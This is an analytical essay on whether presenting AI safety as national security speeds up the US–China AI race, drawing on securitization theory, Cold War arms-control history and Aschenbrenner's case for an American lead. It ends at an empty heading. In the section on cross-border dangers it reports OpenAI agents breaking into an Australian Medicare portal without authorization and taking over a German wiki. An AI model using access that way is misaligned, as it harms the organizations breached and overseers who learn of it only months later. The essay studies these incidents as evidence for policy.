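# Does Framing AI Safety as National Security Intensify the US–China Race?

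## The claim and the arguments on each side

Many Americans who want safer artificial intelligence argue for it on national security grounds, saying that safe AI protects the United States and helps it stay ahead of China. Critics respond that this framing is itself harmful because it presents AI as a contest that one country must win. They say a country that believes it must win takes fewer precautions and pushes its rival to do the same. Much of the critics' vocabulary comes from securitization theory, the study of how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival. The dispute is about cause and effect, so evidence can settle much of it.

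National-security framing means presenting AI safety mainly as a way to protect one country, often against a named rival. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or accepts more risk, because it fears the other will get there first. In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Export controls are government limits on sending goods, software or know-how abroad, and in AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

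A race in this sense doesn't need a finish line, so the term can apply to AI even though people on opposite sides of the argument deny that AI has one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" partly on that ground. So does Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the company, a leading American AI developer, argues for a longer American lead over China.

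### The competition in late 2026

The United States leads China by months in models and by years in computing power. In November the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that American labs were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that the country had roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one. Export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Observers disagree about the trend. In September Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world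 debates the risks of AI*, described China as catching up fast and quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, the same as Wang's upper estimate of the existing gap. Ahmed blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Chinese developers are also competing in other ways, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes one such effort, to win users around the world with cheaper, open models.

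### Which dangers, and why some cross borders

In the debate over China, "AI safety" mostly refers to three dangers: loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system; misuse, above all for cyberattacks and biological weapons; and accidents with military AI.

The control problem has already caused a mild incident across a national border. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They did not reach individual medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the Australian government learned of the breach almost three months late, and Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI itself had not known for months.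 Parrack lists other cases from the same summer, including a German software wiki that the agents turned into their own message board, and counts more than 100 organizations that OpenAI has since notified. Australia is an American ally, and nobody at OpenAI had targeted it. The same fault could as easily have led the agents into a Chinese ministry's network, and officials there would have had to decide whether the breach was an accident or an attack.

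Misuse of AI can also harm other countries. A person with a capable model could design a pathogen or attack a power grid from "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi", as *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) puts it, and an epidemic would spread beyond the country that failed to prevent it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon ranks this danger above war between the great powers. Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence but could help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Military accidents involve a second country almost by definition. Arbel and Tokson expect commanders in a race to hand too many decisions to machines because machines are faster. They see an early example in Ukraine, where both armies fly drones that can select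 and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

### Three statements that people run together

Someone who says AI safety is a matter of national security may mean that safety helps America beat China, that China is the safety threat, or that AI threatens both countries. These claims call for different policies.

At a Senate hearing in June 2026, lawmakers of both parties warned that the United States could lose its technological edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards on AI (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026). This is the claim that safety helps America win, usually by building trust. Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) suggests that clear leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad. A more modest claim, often presented as the same argument, is that America can adopt safety measures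 without losing its lead. Senator Mark Warner made this claim in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports it by putting the cost of safety rules at 1 or 2 percent and America's lead in computing power at tenfold. The modest claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish that safety helps America win. Parrack comes close to joining the two claims by observing that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be as fast as rushing, or faster.

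The Washington Examiner opinion article *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* asks for rigorous security evaluations but also warns that in so close a race "delay favors the challenger". By that reasoning, if safety is valued because it helps win the race, a precaution that takes time has to be justified by its competitive benefit, whatever danger it averts.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is an example of the claim that China is the threat. The company counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to powerful AI. Its first argument is that Chinese labs are less careful: only 3 of the 13 top labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and in American government tests one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique,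 compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Its second argument is that the Party would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. This would hold even if Chinese models were perfectly safe, so it is more about who controls AI than whether AI is safe. Cruder versions of the claim ignore this distinction. A month later, Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that American officials were casting their own country as the superhero.

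One example of the claim that AI threatens both countries is a letter that 17 senators sent to President Trump just before a September 2026 summit. They asked for a formal agreement with China on developing and testing frontier models, with technical means of verifying that each side complies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

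A person can believe all three. Anthropic, for example, supports safety talks with Chinese experts, though it thinks they are most promising when the American lead is large. In practice, however, the three beliefs tend to favor different policies: testing and standards, tighter export controls, or negotiation. The national security framing also doesn't require a rival. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined consumer, civic and AI safety organizations in asking the Senate for binding standards on advanced AI (ARI, 2026). The signatories said that national security was at stake but did not mention China. The critics' argument is strongest against the claim that China is the threat and fairly weak against a letter like this one.

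### The critics' causal chain

Arbel and Tokson give the fullest recent version of the argument. Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) gave an earlier one, aimed at AI companies that had begun to describe AI as a struggle between nations. The critics' combined argument has five steps.

**Higher stakes.** Officials who hear that second place means subjugation will accept more danger to avoid it. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match human ones. Such beliefs can matter even if they are false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. But Vance and Hegseth were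 arguing for speed, so their words are weaker evidence about what happens when people mention China to get safety rules. This link would be supported if officials rated defeat as worse, or tolerated more risk, after hearing the safety case put in terms of China. It fails if they held the same views beforehand.

Critics argue that the national security framing weakens AI rules in the United States. If losing to China is intolerable, any rule that might slow American companies looks like help for China. Trump has made this argument directly, and Representative Babin wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race depends on smart policy and not on government control. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) had described "We can't lose to China" as a line that ends conversations. The strongest evidence for the critics would be bills that lost votes because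 of this argument. Opponents of regulation also cite cost and innovation, and if those arguments would have defeated the same bills, then China was only the excuse. Rules that passed because of fear of China would be direct evidence against the critics.

Framing AI safety as national security could increase secrecy, because a government that regards frontier models as strategic assets has reason to hide how they work and how they fail. Werner thought that protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would probably require the handling rules for top-secret intelligence. Outside researchers and the Chinese government would then see less. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, considers that kind of uncertainty about a rival's capabilities the main source of danger. Evidence of this effect would be safety information that companies or agencies once published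 and now withhold on security grounds. Secrecy alone is weak evidence, since companies also keep secrets from one another for commercial reasons, and Anthropic notes that Chinese labs too are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

Critics argue that the framing could provoke China through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor creates this dilemma because each side reads the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Brundage and Werner write that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into a national champion, or move sooner against Taiwan. They added, in April 2025, that Beijing did not seem to hold that view yet. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten doubts that Chinese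 leaders believe in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because they appear so relaxed about American models being ahead.

This link is the hardest to test. Changes in Chinese budgets or timetables after American statements would support it, but those statements tend to come with export controls, which could also cause such changes. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has the same reason to want Chinese ones whether Washington justifies the ban on grounds of safety, trade or rivalry. To show that the framing is responsible, critics need evidence that China reacted to the words themselves, or that Washington would not have imposed the controls without the framing.

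One argument is that national security framing reduces cooperation, because a country that sees every gain for its rival as its own loss will distrust an offer to manage a shared danger. Arbel and Tokson say this view draws attention away from common safety standards, a measured pace of development and agreements on military AI. ABC News reported a small instance in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown while asking Washington to keep its chip restrictions, and China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It would be strong evidence for the argument if talks collapsed or shrank and negotiators blamed this sort of language. Agreements reached while the language was at its harshest would be evidence against it.

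Some links in this argument could hold even if others failed. Weaker American rules, for example, would make American models more dangerous even if Beijing ignored the framing. The argument also rests on the premise that a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps disputes this, arguing that a quick and transparent race might shorten the period in which each side has to guess at the other's strength. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes companies cut corners. Kreps's case depends on the race being transparent, and the critics expect the framing to make it less so.

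### Two replies

Defenders of the framing say that only security institutions can get safety measures to take hold. The signatories of the ARI letter complained that voluntary promises go only as far as companies let them. Parrack argues that frontier labs are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state's spies and would probably need the government's help. Even Werner conceded that rivalry with China was almost the only argument that still persuaded both American parties to commit government resources. These points support strong government, but it is less clear that they show only security agencies can do the job. Arbel and Tokson point out that advanced economies already regulate prescription drugs, toxic chemicals and cars by weighing costs and benefits, without an emergency. The defenders' case would be stronger if safety measures took hold only once defense or intelligence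 bodies backed them, and weaker if a civilian regulator did the same work as well.

The other reply is that the race would exist without the framing. Anthropic notes that China launched its Made in China 2025 program and its national chip fund years before the American export controls. Werner cites a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund, announced in May 2024, as retaliation for American restrictions, but also says it was the third such round in a decade. Commercial rivalry adds pressure unrelated to Beijing, and Brundage finds that companies are already cutting corners because of it. Arbel and Tokson grant that ordinary competition would continue without race talk. They claim only that ordinary competition would leave developers more time for testing and safeguards.

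The defenders' reply, if correct, shows that the framing did not start the race, but the framing could still intensify it. The two sides should be arguing about how much it does. If Chinese and commercial AI development accelerated at the same rate before and after the framing spread, that would favor the defenders, while a jump that neither chip controls nor commercial rivalry can explain would favor the critics. Anthropic agrees with the critics that a neck-and-neck contest pushes labs to release models too early and makes governments reluctant to regulate, and concludes that the United States should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But a rival may see the pursuit of that lead as the kind of threat the security dilemma describes.

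## How an issue becomes a matter of security

The critics' argument assumes that words can change what officials will accept, and securitization theory describes how that happens. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, set out the theory most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional view that security is about survival but applied it to economic, environmental, political and societal matters as well as military ones.

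Three years earlier, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver had objected to the common belief that more security is always better for a country. He argued that "security" is a speech act, meaning that saying it does something, as making a promise or a bet does. A state official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. The model is war, in which a threat to sovereignty comes before every other question because a country that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide anything else for itself. The usual weighing of pros and cons is therefore postponed.

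### From a claim to a policy

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) cites the recommendation as an example of what securitization can make acceptable. Although the recommendation called for speed rather than safety, it clearly illustrates each step of the theory.

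The speaker, or securitizing actor, needs authority. Wæver thought only elites speaking for institutions could get a security claim accepted. The commission has that standing because Congress created it to study China, though it can't fund such a program or order anyone to build it. The companies that would build it are what the 1998 book calls functional actors, because they influence the decision without making the claim or being the thing in danger. A company that publicly warns about Chinese AI, as Anthropic did in May 2026, becomes a securitizing actor itself.

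The speaker must then claim that something threatens survival. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense only if coming second would be a disaster, as a German atomic bomb would have been in 1944. Theorists call the thing that needs protection the referent object, and in this case it is the American nation. Other speakers name all of humanity instead, which is called macrosecuritization.

The next element is the audience, which here is Congress. In a 2003 definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver treat securitization as something a political community comes to believe together. Until the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". In an earlier essay, Wæver gave the audience less weight and held that a problem is one of security "when the elites declare it to be so". By that standard, a president acting alone could securitize AI. The later version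 is more useful for testing the critics' argument because it allows for the audience to reject the claim.

If Congress accepted the claim, it could justify measures it would normally reject. The army ran the original Manhattan Project in secret, and most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing its purpose. A modern version might be similarly secret, or exempt from environmental and safety rules.

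The clearest sign that Congress had rejected the security argument would be members treating China's progress as ordinary competition, in which second place is unwelcome but bearable. They might hold public hearings, compare the program with other uses of the money and fund a modest research grant. Silence would be weaker evidence, since Congress ignores many recommendations for lack of time. Members who agreed about the danger but thought private companies would move faster would have accepted the argument and rejected only the remedy. Congress might even fund the program for the sake of jobs in members' districts, without ever accepting the security argument. The reasons members gave, in public and in private, would therefore be better evidence than the vote alone.

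Wæver's example of a failed speech act is the collapse of communist rule in Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. The region's governments had long called dissent a threat to the survival of the system, and in earlier crises a new leader had rallied the elite by calling for order. In 1989, after years of economic failure, nobody was willing to do so. The audience that mattered was inside the regime. In Washington, too, the decisive audience for a claim about AI may be a few hundred officials and legislators, so public polls may be a poor measure of whether the claim has succeeded.

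### Security as routine

Scholars of the Paris School think the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to dramatic declarations. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* lists their work, which it calls insecuritization theory, among the most prominent European approaches and associates it with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans. On their account, security grows out of the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, who keep databases, fill in forms and decide whom to check. Each new practice extends the last one a little, without anyone having to announce an emergency.

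AI has already entered this kind of work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention two parts of the Department of Homeland Security that have become involved, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the office for countering weapons of mass destruction. If an official in one of them added a question about Chinese employees to a form for AI companies, there would be no speech or vote at which an audience could refuse. Over some years, such forms might do more to separate American and Chinese researchers than anything a senator said.

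Securitization doesn't have to end in emergency measures. Even the Copenhagen definition requires only that an audience's acceptance of the threat claim make it possible to call for such measures, and a government may then choose something milder. *Societal security and social psychology* (Theiler, 2003) describes responses ranging from restrictions on foreign films to pre-emptive war. Critics of national-security framing can therefore show that it has had an effect without finding a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But this breadth also makes their claim harder to disprove, because if every new form of response counts as securitization, an observer can find it almost anywhere.

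### Taking an issue out of security

Wæver summed up the opposite process, desecuritization, as "less security, more politics!" During the Cold War the Eastern European governments treated most contact with the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them an excuse to suppress it. Under Willy Brandt, West Germany first set out to stabilize the existing order in the East. This was meant to weaken the excuse, so that the two sides could negotiate over human rights and other contacts as ordinary matters. Wæver thinks the policy probably softened the regimes, but doesn't credit it with bringing them down. If the Chinese Communist Party came to see American AI as a danger to its own survival, as Brundage and Werner fear it might, the West German precedent suggests that reassurance would have to come before much cooperation on safety.

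Some issues may be best left unsecuritized from the start, and Wæver thought environmental damage was one of them. Buzan had pointed to the security label's "enormous power" to mobilize people, which is also why AI safety advocates use it. But the field of security developed around contests of will between states, whereas polluters usually don't intend the harm they do. Wæver also repeated political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that security language encourages "us vs. them" thinking, and added that it draws attention away from a country's own contribution to the problem.

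Loss of control over AI resembles pollution in that nobody intends it, and an American laboratory could cause it without any help from China. People who hear it called a national security threat will tend to look for an enemy, and China is the obvious candidate. The label better fits deliberate harms, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights or a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen. Wæver described this tendency but did not measure it, though it is a plausible reason why an argument about safety might turn into one about China.

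The usual alternative is to treat a danger as a risk and manage it by regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues that distinguishes threats, risks and ordinary politics:

| Approach | How speakers describe the problem | What they can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something could destroy what they want to protect | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
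| Risk | Certain conditions could lead to harm later | Precautions and safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | Government can measure it and adjust to it | Trade-offs against other goods |

The researchers applied the scheme to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press, marking passages with thirty codes and counting how often each appeared. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The commission's report referred to China 696 times.

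Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the main driver is institutional, because security bodies have the job of talking about enemies, while civilian departments treat the same worries as administrative matters. They also consider the party in power, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, but call that evidence inconclusive. Comparing the commission's report with Biden's order can't separate the two explanations, because the report dates from 2019, under Trump. Another of their examples, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report in which "militarization" reached 43.7 percent, was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so military vocabulary was to be expected. Because they chose government reports that already dealt with AI as a risk or a security matter, their counts can't show how common such language is in government as a whole.

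The article discusses consequences through reasoning and examples. A government that fears AI-designed bioweapons might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect other countries too. Rules that protect model weights from Chinese spies would also keep them from terrorists. But if leaders care most about beating a rival, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect more military AI, less caution and, in the extreme case, an attack on the rival's data centers. They conclude that the choice between protecting a nation and protecting humanity matters less than how speakers describe the threat and which measures follow. That seems right, and it means the critics' objections apply only to framing that centers on a rival. However, the study measured language, so it can't show that threat language produced worse policy.

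They would prefer governments to manage AI as a risk and eventually as ordinary politics, though they admit that risk management has drawbacks, such as a constant low-level sense of insecurity. The approaches are also less distinct than the table suggests. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and test results, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to normal practice in the drug and aviation industries. Yet the legal basis for that rule was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government mobilize industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

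### Objections to the theory

If Congress funded a Manhattan Project for AGI, a securitization theorist could say that it did so because it had accepted the threat, and then cite the funding as proof of that acceptance. This circular argument would redescribe the policy without explaining it. A researcher needs evidence of acceptance from before the decision, such as a legislator who opposed the program, heard the security argument and changed sides. The theory also predicts poorly. It doesn't explain why actors securitize one issue and not another, and Wæver admitted that the failure of 1989 surprised even analysts who used the speech-act approach. In the dispute over AI, the theory is useful for suggesting where to look for evidence.

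A threat can be both real and securitized. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive, and that speaker may also be right. Theiler thinks most of the Copenhagen scholars would accept that the Nazi threat to Jews and Iraq's threat to Kuwait were real. OpenAI agents broke into an Australian government portal, and that happened regardless of how anyone later described it. Showing that someone has securitized AI therefore does not show that the danger is exaggerated. Critics still have to argue that treating the danger as an emergency makes it worse.

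Bill McSweeney, the critic who gave the Copenhagen School its name, according to University Post, made a related point. In *Identity and security* (1996), he wrote that to rely on perceptions alone would "turn security policy over to demagogues and paranoiacs", so someone has to check the fears against the facts. His main target, though, was a 1993 book in which Wæver, Buzan and others argued that societies as well as states can need protection, and that what a society protects is its identity. McSweeney complained that they treated identity as a fact to be discovered, when people negotiate it and political leaders manipulate it. In Northern Ireland or the former Yugoslavia, separate identities might be a result of the conflict rather than its cause.

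Buzan and Wæver answered in 1997 that people do make identities, but that identities, once made, can stay stable for a long time, so an analyst may treat them as fixed while studying a particular event. Theiler finds this convincing but is less satisfied with their habit of writing about a society as if it were a person with wishes of its own, and proposes correcting the theory with findings from social psychology about why individuals defend their groups.

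A more recent and much angrier dispute began in 2019, when Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit argued that the theory was founded partly on racist thought. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, Wæver and Buzan (2020) accused them of misattributing quotations, making unsupported assertions, and confusing what the theory does not do with what it cannot do. The dispute has little bearing on whether talk of China changes AI policy.

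Companies, soldiers, regulators and scientists in the United States and China want different things, but people who describe an AI race usually write as if each country had a single will. McSweeney would also ask whose interests a security claim serves. One of the threat-based texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied is a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which presents the United States as the defender of a free world under threat from China. They point out that Aschenbrenner also founded an AI investment firm. That is a reason to check the essay's claims against other evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. And if hostile identities can result from a conflict, talk of a race may create some of the hostility it appears to describe.

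## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that it matters fairly little whether speakers want to protect a nation or all of humanity, but the political scientist Nathan Sears thought it mattered a great deal. In a dissertation on why states neglect threats to the whole species, defended at the University of Toronto in 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), Sears argued that great powers fail to act when they fear each other more than the danger they share. Others have since taken up his argument in the dispute over AI.

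Sears built on an idea from Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. Their theory had mostly dealt with the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. A threat claim finds an audience easily at that level, since a government can warn its own citizens about a foreign army. A claim about a threat to humanity has no such ready audience, because humanity has no shared parliament to persuade. Some claims about threats to something larger than a state, such as a civilization or the whole species, still succeed, and Buzan and Wæver called these macrosecuritizations. A macrosecuritization can lead people to see many local conflicts as part of a larger one. During the Cold War, for example, outsiders treated a civil war in Angola as a battle between communism and the West.

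In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori examines four candidates for macrosecuritization from the scholarly literature: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The Cold War and the war on terror both set one part of humanity against another, so a large referent object (the thing to be protected) doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sears was interested in humanity securitization, in which everyone needs protection, usually from a technology. Buzan and Wæver doubted its prospects. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, Lewis-Jones quotes their judgment that claims at this level had "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", though they thought that could change.

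### Sears's theory of failure

By Sears's definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do too little to "reduce or neutralize the danger". The great powers decide the outcome because no world authority can act on humanity's behalf. Their leaders hear two competing accounts, one of a danger to everybody that calls for mutual restraint and the other of a dangerous rival that calls for national strength. The great powers can reach a consensus if the first account prevails, but if the second does, they compete and the shared danger remains or grows.

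Sears thought three conditions influence which account leaders accept. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a government will be warier of limits when it can't tell which side those limits will favor in ten years. The second is the power and interests of domestic actors, such as scientists, armed forces and weapons makers, who compete to persuade the state. The third is leaders' own beliefs about threats.

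The dissertation covers ten episodes. Four count as full or partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons, and the spread of nuclear weapons. The six failures are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. Sears studied atomic energy, biological weapons, and AI in depth.

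### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb saw early that it could endanger everyone. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the weapon, hoping to prevent an arms race. They refused, and agreed to have Bohr watched for leaks. After Hiroshima the idea of international control gained ground, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created an atomic energy commission. That March an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, because it thought inspectors alone would not catch a country determined to cheat.

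President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. On June 14, 1946, Baruch began by telling the commission it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with these words. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

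Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up such controls. The two governments never agreed on the order. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its program while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have disarmed under Gromyko's plan with no way to check what the Soviets were doing. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

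All three of Sears's conditions were unfavorable. Power was shifting quickly, because one country had the weapon and others expected to get it. Within the United States, the scientists who favored international control lost influence to officials who wanted to preserve the monopoly. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 journal article, takes up Sears's account. As for the leaders, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

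The same author points out that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. The disagreement was reasonable, since the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons, and giving them up had become very difficult.

Few diplomats have appealed to human survival as directly as Baruch did in his speech, yet his plan failed, which makes it harder to argue that the right language would have saved it. Sears's theory can still explain the failure if the speech did not reflect the beliefs that governed American policy, and Baruch's terms do suggest that the government wanted to keep its advantage until the last stage. But in that case public rhetoric is a poor guide to those beliefs, and researchers have to study private reasoning and negotiating positions.

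### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

In 1968 Britain proposed separating biological weapons from chemical ones, which were harder to ban because armies valued them more. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union, and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Officials and advisers had appealed to him largely on the basis of American interests. They argued that the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need germs, which were unreliable on a battlefield, and that a poor country might use germs to offset American strength. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it provided for no inspections.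 A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused might hold a veto.

Sears's conditions were more favorable here. Each superpower could already destroy the other, so giving up germ weapons would not upset the balance of power. The US Army's biological program was small compared with American nuclear forces and had few powerful defenders.

But the Soviet government secretly expanded its own program after signing. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. The program employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted that the program existed only in 1992.

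Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the convention should count as a success, given that the Soviets went on to build the largest biological weapons program ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. By Sears's own definition it should count as half a success at most, because the danger from American germ weapons largely disappeared while the danger from Soviet ones grew. Both governments had publicly accepted the humanity account, but the Soviets kept treating germs as a national asset. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation. Their distrust fits Sears's view that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of a shared danger. It also means that a signed treaty is weak evidence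 that fear of the rival has faded.

### Artificial intelligence since 2014

Sears began his AI case in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking brought the idea of an AI catastrophe to the wider public. Governments soon became more interested in leading the field. In 2017 China announced a plan to become the world's main AI center by 2030, and President Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Sears concluded that the great powers had securitized AI mainly as a source of national supremacy. Conditions looked more like 1946 than 1972, since China's rise was unsettling the distribution of power and nobody knew how useful AI would be to armies.

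Sears finished weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his AI case describes leaders who had seen little of what AI could do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Oil companies never said anything so damaging about their own product, which is one reason a warning about AI might be heeded more than early warnings about climate change were. A pause in AI development would also require sacrifices from far fewer people than a rapid end to fossil fuels. The United States and China would still be rivals, but both points suggest that Sears's verdict on AI was provisional.

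### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript, on June 4, 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence before the end of the decade, and thinks billions of automated scientists could then compress a century of weapons development into less than ten years. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even allow one country to find and disable another's nuclear weapons.

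Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building faster and stealing what it lacks. He wrote that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that American AI labs were so poorly guarded that spies could steal their algorithms or model weights. He fears that if the Communist Party got superintelligence first, it could use robot police and near-perfect surveillance to make its rule permanent.

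He also argues that a lead of only two months would leave the United States no time to check whether it could control its own systems. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a dangerous point, or give much of its computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. An international safety treaty "seems fanciful" to him, because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by winning. The superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s, he argues, because each kept thousands of warheads and cheating would have gained them little, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage in months. So he thinks the United States should secure its lead and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules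 and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner reduces the argument to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We need to not screw it up." The last covers both mutual annihilation and the possibility that people cannot fully control what they have built.

This plan resembles Baruch's, in which the United States offered the Soviet Union a share in the benefits of atomic energy in 1946 in return for strict controls. The Soviet Union preferred to catch up. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few atomic bombs could not stop the Soviet program, whereas superintelligence might leave China with no alternative to the deal. But that prospect would give Beijing a strong reason to act before the American lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner warns that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous".

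### China as the existential threat

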